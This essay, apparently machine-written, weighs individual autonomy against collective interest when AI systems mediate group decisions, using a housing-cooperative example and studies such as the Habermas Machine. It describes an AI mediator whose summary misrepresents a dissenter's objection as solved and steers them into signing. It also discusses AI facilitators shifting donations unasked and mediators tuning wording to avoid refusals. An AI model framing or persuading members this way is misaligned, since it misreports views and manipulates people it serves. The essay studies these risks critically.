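# Individual autonomy and collective interests when AI mediates group decisions

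## What is in conflict when an AI helps a group decide

Committees, cooperatives and citizens' assemblies have begun to use AI systems in deliberation, when members exchange and weigh reasons before deciding. An AI mediator is an AI system that acts between members and shapes what they read, say or decide together. It may summarize hundreds of comments on one page, draft a position for everyone to sign, or vote on behalf of an absent member. This can help a group reach a decision that serves it well, but it can also weaken a member's control over what they believe, what they say and what binds them. The ethical question is how to weigh the benefit to the group against this loss of control.

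Suppose five people own a building as a housing cooperative. The pipes need replacing, and the contractor offers two schedules. On the fast one, a crew drills from seven in the morning until six in the evening and finishes in six weeks. On the slow one, the crew comes only in the late afternoon, and the work continues into the winter. Four members want the fast schedule because they are out all day and want their bathrooms back. The fifth works nights, goes to bed at eight in the morning, and would hardly sleep for six weeks.

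The five are seldom home at the same time, so they ask an AI to settle the plan. It talks to each of them separately. The night worker, typing at the end of a shift, raises the problem of sleep. The AI asks what would make the fast schedule bearable, and the night worker replies that a friend has a sofa, which might work some of the time. That evening the AI sends all five a one-page summary and a draft agreement to the fast schedule. In the summary, it reports broad support for finishing quickly and one concern about daytime noise, and says the member who raised the concern has found a solution. Four members sign within the hour. The night worker reads the page on the bus to work, sees the four signatures, and signs too.

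The night worker is now bound by an agreement and credited with a solution that they would not have written. This happened without anyone lying or making a threat, and the fast schedule may even be the better one.

### Autonomy and freedom from interference

The night worker was free in one sense, because nobody stopped them from refusing. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, called this sense "negative": people are free to the extent that others do not obstruct what they could otherwise do. Berlin noted that negative liberty depends on how far control reaches, whoever holds it, so a liberal-minded despot could allow subjects a great deal of it. An AI that picked sensible plans for the cooperative and otherwise let everyone live as they pleased would be such a despot. Its subjects would lack what Berlin called positive liberty, which starts from the wish to be one's own master and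 to act on one's own reasons and purposes.

Autonomy belongs with positive liberty. People are autonomous when they govern their own beliefs, choices and commitments by reasons they accept as their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns the independence and authenticity of the desires that move one to act. A person can therefore give up some freedom and keep their autonomy. If the night worker had argued the matter out with the others, learned that the pipes would not last the winter, and signed for that reason, the six weeks would still have been wretched, but the night worker would have been keeping a commitment they had made for their own reasons.

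It is harder to say what makes a reason one's own. The most influential answer comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished people's desires from their desires about those desires. On the bus, the night worker had two first-order desires: to sleep in the coming weeks and not to be the awkward neighbour. The night worker may also have a second-order desire not to be ruled by the fear of awkwardness. For Frankfurt, people act freely when they are moved by the desire they want to be moved by and stand behind it wholeheartedly. If the night worker signed out of a fear they did not want to be moved by, they did not sign freely in this sense, although no one applied any pressure. Frankfurt was writing about free will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out, and later writers adopted his account as a model of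 autonomy.

Gerald Dworkin, another philosopher, at first required identification of this kind but later loosened the requirement, partly in response to the objection that people have many traits that are authentically theirs but that they do not approve of. His revised view requires only that people be able to ask whether they identify with their desires. Strictly speaking, a person on a hurried bus ride still has that capacity, but a mediator that always presents members with finished texts gives them little opportunity to use it.

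Both versions run into a regress. If an oppressive upbringing or a clever message can plant a desire, it can also plant the endorsement of that desire, and then the endorsement itself needs checking. Philosophers such as John Christman and Alfred Mele responded by requiring that the reflection have the right kind of history and be free of manipulation and other distorting influences. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) sorts these theories into "structural" ones, such as Frankfurt's, and "procedural" ones, such as Dworkin's and Christman's. The difference matters for AI mediators because a mediator often supplies the material on which members reflect. If a skilful chat had left the night worker wholeheartedly in favour of the fast schedule, the worker would pass Frankfurt's test, which concerns how the worker's desires fit together at the moment of signing. Applying Christman's test would mean reading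 the chat to see whether it had manipulated the worker.

Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, distinguishes two values that the word "autonomy" covers: sovereignty, which is having the final word over what happens, and non-alienation, which is living by one's deep commitments. Enoch imagines a dieter who cannot resist a dessert and a son who takes the plate away. The son brings the dieter's life closer to the dieter's commitments but deprives the dieter of the final word. The night worker, however, had the final word on whether to sign, and if loyalty to the house is among their deepest commitments, the plan may even have been in keeping with it. So a complaint about the AI has to be about how the night worker came to sign. Enoch also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, which single decisions can have more or less of. This suits AI mediation, which will seldom take away anyone's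 self-government altogether but may reduce it a little in one decision after another.

### Three meanings of the collective interest

The four members can say that the fast schedule is in the cooperative's interest. The implications for the night worker depend on what "interest" means.

It could mean the members' total welfare. The fast schedule is then better if the four together gain more than the fifth loses, which is far from obvious, since four people's convenience may matter less than one person's health. On this reading, the night worker's welfare counts as much as anyone else's but no more, so a large enough gain to the others outweighs any loss. *The Common Good*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes classical utilitarianism as requiring impartial concern for the pleasures and pains of all sentient creatures, which include the neighbours and the contractor's crew.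 An AI told to maximise only the members' welfare would therefore leave out people whom the theory counts.

The collective interest could also be a good that the members share and have to look after together because of their relationship to one another. For a family, the home is such a good. If it catches fire, everyone fights the fire without asking whose room they are saving. Perhaps failing pipes are a little like a fire, and the night worker ought to put up with the drill. But every member also needs a home they can sleep in, so the night worker may be defending the shared good, even though the drill threatens it for only one person. Whether the claim is private or common then depends largely on whether it is described as "one concern about daytime noise" or as "the building should stay habitable for everyone who lives in it." The AI's summary used the first description, and the four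 members who read it had no reason to suspect that there was another.

Philosophers of the common good disagree about how far members should put their private interests aside. On "communal" views, members should reason from interests that all of them share as members. "Distributive" views take members' competing claims into account and settle them by a principle of fairness. One such principle is John Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only where they make the prospects of the worst-off group as good as possible. Applied to five neighbours, it would favour the slow schedule if the member without sleep is the worst off.

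Philosophers also disagree about which interests are common. For Aristotle, the shared good is a life of joint activity, which includes coordinating that life. On this view, a cooperative would lose something by handing the decision to an AI, even if the AI chose perfectly. Rawls and other liberals include each person's ability to shape a private life by their own choices among the common interests. Each member's self-government is then part of the collective interest, so a mediator that overrides a member harms the group as well as the member.

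The collective interest may instead consist of the aims that the members have jointly adopted. If all five voted in the spring to finish before winter, the night worker has a reason to accept the fast schedule that no sum of welfare could provide. If the house rules promise quiet to anyone who works nights, the other four have a similar reason to protect the night worker's sleep. If the five have agreed only that the pipes need replacing, their aim doesn't determine the pace. Berlin wrote that where people agree on ends, the remaining questions are technical ones, "capable of being settled by experts or machines". The cooperative treated its dispute as technical, but an AI cannot settle the plan without deciding how much sleep one member should lose for the comfort of the other four, and the members had not agreed on that.

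### Four jobs for an AI mediator

The cooperative's AI did several things at once. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2025) helps distinguish them. It surveys projects from roughly the year after GPT-4's release in 2023, in which researchers and engineers tried to improve democratic decisions with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The projects used the models for four tasks: summarising, aggregating, representing and facilitating.

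**Summarising** affects both the agenda and what members believe about one another. In Recursive Public, a project that grew out of Taiwan's scheme for public consultation, participants posted short statements online and a language model condensed and clustered their arguments. This produced a list of priorities for AI policy, and the participants then deliberated about one of them. A topic omitted from the summary can therefore be left out of the deliberation. Lazar and Manuali cite evidence that models of the time kept what many people had written and missed rare but important points. Newer models may do better, but any summary has to leave something out, and an objection raised by one member in five is easy to omit or understate.

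**Aggregating** affects members' words and can affect the result. An ordinary aggregation rule, a procedure that turns members' rankings, ratings or judgments into one result for the group, works on a fixed list of options, whereas a language model can write new ones. In the project Generative Social Choice, GPT-4 used participants' opinions to draft statements that were meant to attract more support than anything the participants had written. Lazar and Manuali report that 84 per cent of participants thought the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". That is a striking figure for such a subject, but they wonder whether such drafts succeed by being vague. The worry is reasonable, because all five members of the cooperative could endorse "prompt completion with consideration for everyone's needs" even if the drilling still started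 at seven.

Another project had a model build policy proposals from the statements that drew the least disagreement. This method excludes any point that four in five members reject, however good the reasons for it. Lazar and Manuali's main objection is that nobody can retrace how a language model got from the members' opinions to its draft, whereas someone who loses a show of hands can count the hands. Being able to check the result matters for legitimacy, which gives members reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it.

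When AI **represents** members, it affects the vote. A preference predictor is a model that estimates how a given member would rate or rank options they have not seen. An AI delegate goes further and takes part in a decision on behalf of an absent member. Researchers have trained models on survey data from the 2022 Brazilian election to predict individuals' political preferences, with the idea that the models might one day stand in for those people. For someone who works nights and is on shift whenever the others meet, a delegate could be the only way to take part. Lazar and Manuali object that the delegate brings fixed preferences to a process that exists partly to change them. The night worker might have given way after seeing a neighbour wash from a bucket, as might the neighbours after meeting the night worker in person.

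There is also a danger that a delegate will treat a person as having chosen something only because they would choose it if they were wiser. Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation" long before anyone could build such a delegate. A delegate would do this if it voted for the fast schedule because a well-rested and reasonable night worker would have done so.

**Facilitating** affects what people believe and say before any vote. The news organisation Rappler ran a chatroom in which an AI questioned focus groups, followed up on their answers and turned them into policy ideas for a vote. In another project, Democratic Fine-Tuning, a chatbot talked with participants one at a time and reduced each conversation to a few values. Lazar and Manuali consider facilitation much more benign than the other jobs, and they are right about formal power, since a facilitator has no vote. In the cooperative,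 however, a facilitator's question did the most to decide the outcome. Once the AI had asked what would make the fast schedule bearable, the slow one had little chance of being chosen.

None of these jobs binds anyone by itself. A draft binds the members when they sign it, or when they have agreed beforehand to accept the result. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal decisions and use them in the informal discussion around those decisions. That line is clear enough in a state with parliaments and ballots, but it is harder to draw in a house of five people, where a draft that four have already signed is very nearly a decision.

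### What an AI adds to a human chair

A human chair does all of these jobs too. The chair decides what comes up and when, words the motion, sums up the feeling of the meeting and rings the member who could not come. In Enoch's example, someone knows that their partner gives way more easily after a good dinner, and so raises the question of where to go on holiday only then. The partner keeps the final word and may well enjoy the trip. Enoch's objection is that the timing largely produced the result, so it no longer comes from the partner's own exercise of choice. A chair who rings the night worker at the end of a shift does the same. But a chair cannot avoid having influence, since the question has to come up at some hour and in some words. Anyone who rejects AI mediators merely because they influence people would have to reject chairs as well.

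The first difference software makes is scale. A chair can follow a meeting of twenty, while a language model can question thousands of people and read everything they write. Lazar and Manuali see this as an advantage because it makes taking part easier, and the night worker was able to contribute at an hour when no meeting would have been held, but did so in private. In a meeting, members hear what the chair tells each of them. In five separate chats, a model can make five different cases for the same plan, and no member can compare them. A chair can also call members separately, though in a small group the others tend to find out.

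Prediction strengthens the effect. A good chair guesses what members will accept, but a preference predictor can test a hundred wordings on a model of each member before anyone sees a draft. The night worker then receives the version least likely to provoke a refusal, so their stated agreement is weaker evidence that they accept the reasons for it.

The same mediator works for many groups. Lazar and Manuali argue that the biases of human summarisers probably cancel out over enough cases, and that people can hold a human summariser to account, whereas a model repeats its bias wherever anyone uses it. Biases can cancel only across groups, and only if chairs err in different directions. Fair chairs elsewhere don't help a cooperative whose own chair is unfair. Across a whole society, the contrast between humans and models does hold. If a developer tunes a mediator to prefer whichever schedule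 has the most support, people who work nights will lose in every building that uses it. A correction, such as an instruction to report a lone objection in the objector's own words, spreads just as widely. Lazar and Manuali conclude that because developers can work on a model's summaries directly, it should have to meet a higher standard than a person would.

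## The case for serving the group's aims

Suppose the night worker had refused to sign and the other four had rejected the slow schedule. The five are still exchanging messages in January when a pipe bursts and floods the ground floor. The group hasn't overridden anyone, but one member has lost their home for the winter and the others, including the night worker, have no water.

People who want an AI mediator to seek the best result for the group start from cases in which failing to decide does harm. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes one from American medicine. In the early 2000s, the rules for allocating donated kidneys drew serious objections, including that they might discriminate against the elderly and ignore medical urgency. Patients, doctors and advocates took twenty years and many rounds of public consultation to arrive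 at a new formula, which weighs ten variables and was praised by medical practitioners and patient groups. Some patients presumably died in that time waiting for a kidney that the new formula would have given them.

Those patients had never agreed to the old rules, just as nobody in the cooperative chose leaking pipes. If any change requires everyone's agreement, whoever does best under the current arrangement can keep it by refusing to agree, and the others have to live with it. The status quo deserves some weight because members have usually built their plans around it. But it binds people too, so a mediator doesn't respect everyone's autonomy just by leaving a group deadlocked.

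If each member's interests matter equally, the group should count all of them, including those of members who would suffer from delay. Suppose that, in the pipes example, the fast schedule is worth £600 more than the slow one to each of the four, or £2,400 in all, but costs the night worker the equivalent of £1,500 in lost sleep. The fast schedule then has a net benefit of £900. But if the four can pay £1,200 for a quiet room nearby for the six weeks, they still come out £1,200 ahead in total and the night worker loses nothing. This plan is better than both of the schedules the five were arguing about. An AI that can draft thirty plans in a minute and estimate how each member would react is more likely to find it than five tired people who are never home at the same time.

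Finally, the members can do some things only together. One water pipe runs through all five flats, and no member can replace just their own section. Each member's private plans, even having a bath, therefore depend on the five reaching a decision. A mediator that helps them find common ground gives every member options that none of them has alone, and anyone who values self-government has reason to want those options.

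The argument is good, and it doesn't require anyone to think that majorities are always right. But the outcome depends on the room being cheap. If it cost £3,000, paying for it would leave the house worse off than the slow schedule would, and total welfare would be highest if drilling started at seven and the night worker went without sleep. Anyone who relies on total welfare has to accept that result or add a principle that rules it out.

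### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-tested mediator of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built to help small groups find common ground on political questions. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024).

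A session starts with a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The group usually has five members, and each privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it. A language model uses these paragraphs to draft many candidate group statements, perhaps 32, which differ in wording and in how they combine the opinions.

A second language model, the preference predictor, uses a member's paragraph to compute a score for how much that member would like a candidate statement. The researchers trained it on pairs of statements taken from real participants' rankings. If statements A and B score s(A) and s(B) for a member, the estimated probability that the member prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Sorting the candidates by score produces a predicted ranking for each member.

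Before any member sees a draft, the system feeds these predicted rankings into a simulated election under the Schulze method, a rule for choosing a winner from ranked ballots. The rule compares the candidates two at a time, and a candidate that beats every other one wins. If the results form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the rule compares the strength of the chains of victories.

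In the experiments, the members then received four candidate statements and ranked them themselves. Each member wrote a critique of the winning statement, and the machine used the critiques, the original opinions and that statement to draft revised versions. The members ranked these too, then chose between the two winners. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question.

When Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election, which predicts and counts votes, did most to produce statements that groups endorsed. The drafting mattered less, but it can still add new ideas. In an example from the paper's supplementary materials, five people considered whether voting should be compulsory. The winning statement mainly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government spend money on encouraging turnout instead, which none of the five had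 suggested. Four of them ended up opposed to fining people who don't vote, while the fifth still dissented and had dropped out before the end.

In the election, the dissenter's protection depends on how many of the majority already care about the dissenter. The cooperative would have three candidates, Fast, Slow, and Room, which is the fast schedule with a room that the four pay for. The night worker ranks them Room, Slow, Fast. If the other four all rank them Fast, Room, Slow, then Fast beats Room by four votes to one and wins. If two of the four would feel guilty enough about the fast schedule to prefer paying for the room, then Room beats Fast by three to two, beats Slow by five to nothing, and wins.

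The strength of the dissenter's objection does not affect the result, because a ranking records only the order of preferences. The night worker would rank Fast last whether six weeks of drilling would make them irritable or ill. The argument from equal concern depends on this difference, because it involves adding up gains and losses. Tessler and colleagues have a fair reason for leaving it out, since nobody can reliably compare the strength of different people's preferences, and a system that tried would reward members who exaggerate. But without this information, the Habermas Machine selects the statement that does best in a vote, which may not be the one that does the members most good.

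### What the experiments found

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the machine on 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment, with about 75 groups of six, they compared its first statement with one that a human mediator had written from the same opinions. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and rated its statements as clearer, more informative and of higher quality. The machine produced a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

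The machine's statements won 56 per cent of comparisons with those of the human mediators, which is a modest lead. The mediators were also untrained and came from the same pool as the participants. The result therefore shows that people like the machine's statements slightly better than those of an ordinary person given the job, much like the chair of a housing cooperative. It doesn't show whether a citizens' assembly should dismiss its professional facilitators.

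Revising the statements in response to the critiques increased participants' approval of them, even when the researchers controlled for the extra time and effort involved. Agreement within groups also rose by eight percentage points on average. In an evenly split group of 100, this is equivalent to four people changing sides, making the split 54 to 46. In a comparison condition, people read one another's opinions without mediation, and their views did not converge.

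The movement was not always towards the side that started with more members, and it varied by topic. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), an account of a public talk by Tessler and Bakker, records a question about deeply polarised subjects such as Brexit. Tessler answered that the shifts in opinion were small but significant, and that views on entrenched issues had largely stayed the same.

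The researchers converted the opinions and statements into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to estimate how much the majority's and the minority's opinions had each contributed to the statements. In the first statements, each side's weight was proportional to its size, so a lone dissenter among five would count for about a fifth. After the critiques, the minority's weight was larger than its share of the group. Dissenters presumably had more to criticise, and the machine revised the text in response.

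This is evidence against the suspicion that such a system simply writes down what most people think. But a statement can give weight to a minority's concerns without changing its recommendation. It can give a fifth of its words to the night worker's sleep and still recommend drilling at seven. Christopher Summerfield, one of the researchers, told the press that the machine broadly respects the majority's view while producing a text that "doesn't make the minority feel deeply disenfranchised". The article, in the Taipei Times (2024), also quotes Melanie Garson, a specialist in conflict resolution at University College London, who worried that some minorities may be too small to influence a group statement and yet bear more than their share of its effects, which is the night worker's position in this example.

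The researchers repeated the work with a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people. The Sortition Foundation, an organisation that selects citizens by lottery, recruited them to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in spring 2023 and considered nine questions, on topics including the minimum wage, asylum policy, free childcare and rejoining the European Union. Unlike members of a full citizens' assembly, they did not hear from experts. The results were similar to those from the online samples.

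On some of the nine questions, the views of separate groups moved in the same direction. That would be surprising if the machine merely drew each group towards its own midpoint, so something common to the groups must have moved them. It could have been the better arguments or a slant in the machine's drafts. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues checked whether bias in the statements predicted how participants changed their minds and found no statistical relationship. That makes the first explanation more likely, although the check could detect only slant captured by their measure of a statement's position.

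### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argued that democratic institutions find it hard to combine political equality, in which everyone's voice counts the same, with mass participation and deliberation. A national referendum offers equality and participation, but most voters will not have weighed the reasons. An online forum can have many participants and plenty of argument, but organised or well-resourced people dominate it. A citizens' assembly achieves equality and deliberation by leaving out all but a few hundred people, who are chosen by lot and have a trained facilitator at each table.

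Tessler and colleagues defend AI mediation as a way to ease this conflict. A human facilitator's time limits how many people can deliberate on equal terms, and software is far less constrained by time.

On **equality**, they treat the simulated election like a real one, in which the count, the ballots and the list of candidates can each be fair or unfair. The count is the easiest to defend because it follows a published rule that a group can inspect or replace. The ballots are harder to defend because a model fills them in. Language models may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, and even an accurate count would then include votes that those members would not have cast. Using a larger model is not enough to fix this. The small predictor that the researchers trained on participants' rankings outperformed a much larger general-purpose model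 of the time, so accuracy depends a great deal on whose rankings were used in training.

The list of candidate drafts had the least protection, because the researchers did nothing to make it representative beyond preventing exact duplicates. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) argues that if fairness enters only when people vote on finished statements, the language model that wrote them controls the agenda. The cooperative's members, for example, cannot vote for the paid room if no draft mentions it. The paper proposes building the fairness criterion into the writing itself, so that the system weighs members' interests as it chooses each successive piece of text.

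On **participation**, the case rests more on what AI mediation might do than on results so far. The *Science* experiments used groups of about five, and a human mediator would do nearly as well with groups that small. Between 2022 and 2025, the amount of text that leading models can take in at once grew about a thousandfold, so reading ten thousand opinions is no longer the obstacle. Tessler and colleagues see two other obstacles. A statement that has to please ten thousand people may end up short and bland, and nobody can easily check a summary of a thousand opinions, even for basic errors such as including opinions that no one expressed.

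One proposal is to work in layers. A thousand residents would sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten, and the AI would write a statement of the common ground at each table. It would then treat these statements as opinions, combine them ten at a time, and combine the ten results into a final statement. Residents could inspect the statement at every level, which is a clear advantage over a single opaque summary. The danger is that a view can disappear early. Suppose one resident in ten works nights and these residents are spread evenly, so that each table has one. If they all raise the same objection and every table's statement leaves it out, the second round will not include it, even though a hundred people raised it.

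The Habermas Machine's good record with minorities may not carry over to much larger groups. That record comes from groups of five, in which a dissenter could write a critique. A later paper, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), reports a test in which language models summarised a thousand opinions on each of two questions. The people who gave the opinions also said whether they thought their own view was a minority one. Every model represented the minority opinions less well than the others.

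*Habermolt* (2026) adds that AI has reduced only the mediator's work. Participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so their attention is still the limiting factor. The night worker was brief because the shift had been long, and a faster mediator would not have changed that.

The Habermas Machine offers least in deliberation. At the talk that The GovLab describes, Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative". The machine's designers deliberately set aside the quality of the information people bring. They now suggest adding an AI that answers factual questions or helps members put their views into words, but note that such one-to-one coaching also creates opportunities for manipulation. More fundamentally, the members never meet. Each deals privately with the mediator, as in mediation where the parties sit in separate rooms. People may be franker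 in private, and a confident speaker cannot dominate. But members get little chance to build trust or empathy, which the group may need to carry out what it agreed. Garson made the same complaint about empathy.

In surveys afterwards, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the outcome, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Satisfaction surveys can't answer the objection Palomo Hernández raises on principle in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, that the design overrates agreement and leaves people too little to do.

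### Whether endorsement shows that the group gained

Nearly all the evidence so far is that people approve of statements. The Habermas Machine selects statements by predicted approval, so high approval shows that the selection works. It doesn't show that the group is better off, because approval and benefit could differ in several ways.

One worry, which Lazar and Manuali raised about AI drafting in general, is that a statement might win wide support by being too vague to commit anybody to anything. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this on the winning statements from the virtual citizens' assembly. They measured ambiguity by whether 30 readers, all played by a language model, agreed about what a statement implies in practice. For a statement about reducing the prison population, one test case was a law that would discourage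 judges from giving sentences of under a year. If a share x of the readers judge that the statement supports the case, their disagreement is 4x(1 − x), which is 0 when they all answer alike and 1 when they split evenly. A statement's ambiguity is the average disagreement over 60 cases.

Dong and colleagues then looked at 1,706 ratings of the winning statements from the 203 rounds in which members had started on opposite sides. Vaguer statements drew fewer ratings of "strongly agree" and more that were neutral or only slightly favourable, while the share of people who disagreed hardly changed. Dong and colleagues also found no evidence that vagueness helped on the consultation platform Pol.is, where the more ambiguous proposals in four public discussions did not attract more support from both camps.

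This counts in the machine's favour, but not decisively. In a separate test on university speech rules, the simulated readers' scores correlated only moderately with those of real readers (a rank correlation of 0.48). The comparison also covers only winning statements. If the drafting model tends to produce vague text, all the winners may be vaguer than a good human mediator would have allowed, and comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

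People can also like a process that does not improve the result. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put 879 people into groups of three to divide donations among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. Each group had three rounds, with five minutes of text chat in each. Groups that agreed more closely had more say over the final payout. In the larger of the two studies, with 225 groups, some rounds had no facilitator. In the others, an AI either summarised the discussion or asked questions when it detected a problem such as agreement without reasons.

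Neither kind of facilitator significantly increased agreement, but participants clearly preferred having one. Many said it made sure everyone was heard. But in the transcripts, the gap between talkative and quiet members stayed about the same, and people wrote slightly less when the AI was there. The facilitators did change where the money went. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received 5.5 percentage points less under the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less under the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues think the AI made unusual proposals more influential by repeating them, so that an odd suggestion from one member became the figure everyone discussed.

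The lack of a gain in agreement shouldn't be held against the Habermas Machine. These facilitators joined a live chat and drafted no statements, and the groups already agreed so well, with a median score of 91 out of 100 after the first round's discussion, that there was little to improve. The shifts between charities are also tentative, because they came from an exploratory analysis. The study is still relevant because it shows that how people feel about a process can differ from what the process does. Parisi and colleagues would have reported a success if they had relied on satisfaction, and no effect if they had measured only agreement. Either way, they would have missed that the AI had moved money from one cause to others without anyone asking it to.

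A fall in division doesn't show that the group has gained either, because persuasion can produce one. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two randomised experiments on representative samples of Americans, in which chatbots were designed to bring people's views on the Ukraine war and immigration closer together. In the first, polarisation fell by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. Such a figure can't show whether people moved towards the truth or towards whatever the chatbot favoured. The check for slanted statements in the *Science* experiments therefore supports the case for the machine better than the eight-point rise in agreement does.

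It may be more useful to ask the people who disagreed with a decision. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviews people about their experience of a policy question, then displays those experiences next to the predicted support for each policy. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who had explored the display trusted the process more and considered it more legitimate. A dissenter's acceptance is harder to win than a supporter's, so it is better evidence of whether a decision has treated people fairly. However, it is still a report of how people felt, and Parisi's participants also felt included.

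How much endorsement proves also depends on what the group's interest is taken to be. If it is the aims that members have jointly adopted, informed endorsement nearly settles the matter, because adopting an aim together largely means endorsing it. If it is the members' total welfare, endorsement is weak evidence, because counting signatures doesn't measure how much each signer gave up. Measuring welfare would require going back to the building in March and asking who had slept. The *Science* experiments ended with the vote, and no policy followed from it.

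Tessler and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They use "common ground" to mean what people are willing to accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they believe it, and they describe the machine's statements as proposals for members to criticise, revise or reject. Whether members are willing to continue the discussion from a statement is a reasonable test of such a proposal. But the cooperative's draft bound everyone who signed it, and the night worker could have been willing to discuss the fast schedule without being willing to live with it.

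## The case for putting each member's self-government first

When the drilling starts at seven, the other four members can tell the night worker, "You signed." They think the signature gives them a right to the night worker's cooperation. Philosophers who put self-government first ask where a group could get such a right, and whether an AI that collects signatures can create one. Robert Paul Wolff gave the most extreme answer, concluding that no existing state can have authority over free people. As a new teacher at Columbia University, he had told a class that the course would solve the problem of how a state can have such authority. He admitted defeat halfway through the semester and reached his conclusion later.

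### Authority and the duty to decide for oneself

*In Defense of Anarchism* (Wolff, 1970) defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed. Authority differs from power, since a thief with a gun can take a victim's wallet without having any right to it. It also differs from a good argument, because people obey, in Wolff's sense, only when they do what someone tells them *because* that person tells them to. On a sinking ship, a passenger may follow the captain's orders because everyone else is following them and confusion would cause deaths. The passenger would have followed anyone the others were following, so the captain's authority played no part in the decision.

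Wolff treats autonomy as a duty. People can reason about what they do, so they have to work out for themselves what they ought to do, and they remain responsible even if they let someone else decide. They may listen to advice if they judge for themselves whether it is good. Accepting authority means acting on an order because of where it came from, which violates this duty.

Wolff finds that one arrangement, unanimous direct democracy, escapes the conflict. Everyone votes on every law, and a law passes only if everyone votes for it, so people obey only rules they have willed. Under majority rule, those who lose the vote must obey laws they voted against. They may have promised in advance to accept the result, and Wolff agrees that such a promise binds them. But they could equally have promised to obey a king, or a dictator chosen each day by lot. Wolff therefore calls a democracy founded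 on such a promise "voluntary slavery".

The argument is weakest in how strict it makes the duty of autonomy. Wolff concedes that it can be reasonable to give up some autonomy, as patients do when they commit themselves to whatever treatment a doctor prescribes. If so, people may sometimes give up autonomy for other goods, and the question is when. The concession is still compatible with a more modest claim, that a group that wants to bind a member owes that member a better reason than that the group, or its AI, has decided.

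### What a total leaves out

Wolff's argument concerns who decides. Rawls and Nozick were concerned with what a group may take from one person to benefit others, whoever decides.

In the earlier figures, the fast schedule gains four members £2,400 and costs the night worker £1,500. If one person owned all five flats, they could sensibly accept that loss for that gain, just as people sit through an hour at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism applies this way of choosing, which suits a single life, to a whole society, and so "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". The person who sits through the dentist's appointment is also the one spared the toothache, whereas the night worker gets nothing from the neighbours' bathrooms.

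Utilitarians reply that they do take the distinction between persons seriously, since they count each person's interests separately and give equal interests equal weight. They do count this way, but Rawls objected to adding the interests together. When gains and losses are summed, the more people who gain, the smaller each person's gain can be and still outweigh one person's loss. In a building with 1,501 other residents, a benefit worth £1 to each would outweigh the night worker's £1,500 loss. This matters for AI mediators because their main promise is to involve thousands of people.

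A utilitarian can still point out that towns make such trades whenever they dig up a road outside somebody's bedroom, and that a town that never made them would be unlivable. Rawls's objection shows that a favourable total is not enough to justify these trades to the person who loses, but it doesn't rule them out, and Rawls did not propose giving that person a veto. *Taking the distinction between persons seriously* argues that the distinction shapes Rawls's theory at four levels, from the content of its principles to its conception of political philosophy. His theory replaces the sum with principles of justice, which can still leave someone with less than they wanted.

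Robert Nozick went further in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treating rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. Suppose a dishonest contractor is about to deceive four members, and the AI could prevent this by deceiving the fifth. Preventing four deceptions would justify one if honesty were a goal, but if it is a side constraint, the AI must not deceive the fifth member, even to reduce the total number of deceptions. Nozick based this view on Kant's principle that people are not to be used merely as means. The cooperative is only its five members, not a larger being whose benefit could make up for one member's loss, so deceiving the fifth would mean using one person for the sake of the others.

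Such constraints work well where everyone knows what the rights are. For example, nobody may drug the night worker to get them through six weeks of drilling. But all five own the pipes, and Nozick's theory doesn't determine whether a co-owner's right to repair them includes the right to make noise at nine in the morning. Nozick also left open whether a constraint still applies when keeping it would lead to catastrophe.

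### A predicted vote and a vote

An advocate of self-government need not object to machines. Wolff proposed, "a good deal more than half in earnest", that every American home should have a voting device attached to its television. The networks would broadcast a debate on the nation's business every evening, with expert briefings and an official Public Dissenter to make sure that unusual views got a hearing. On Fridays people would identify themselves by thumbprint and vote on each bill. The device solves the problem of distance while leaving the choice to the voter. (Wolff's scheme uses majority rule, so by Wolff's own argument it leaves the losers no more autonomous than before.)

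A preference predictor is different because it can supply an estimate in place of a choice. Wolff's remarks on parliaments apply to it almost unchanged. If I send an agent to a meeting with instructions on how to vote, the result binds me as if I had been there. It doesn't bind me if my representative votes by guessing what I would have liked, even if the guess is correct and I am pleased with the outcome. In a footnote, Wolff explains that a promise is an act that creates a new obligation, and this reasoning applies to votes too. Even if a friend knows for certain that I would promise to help them move house, I am not bound by that promise until I make it.

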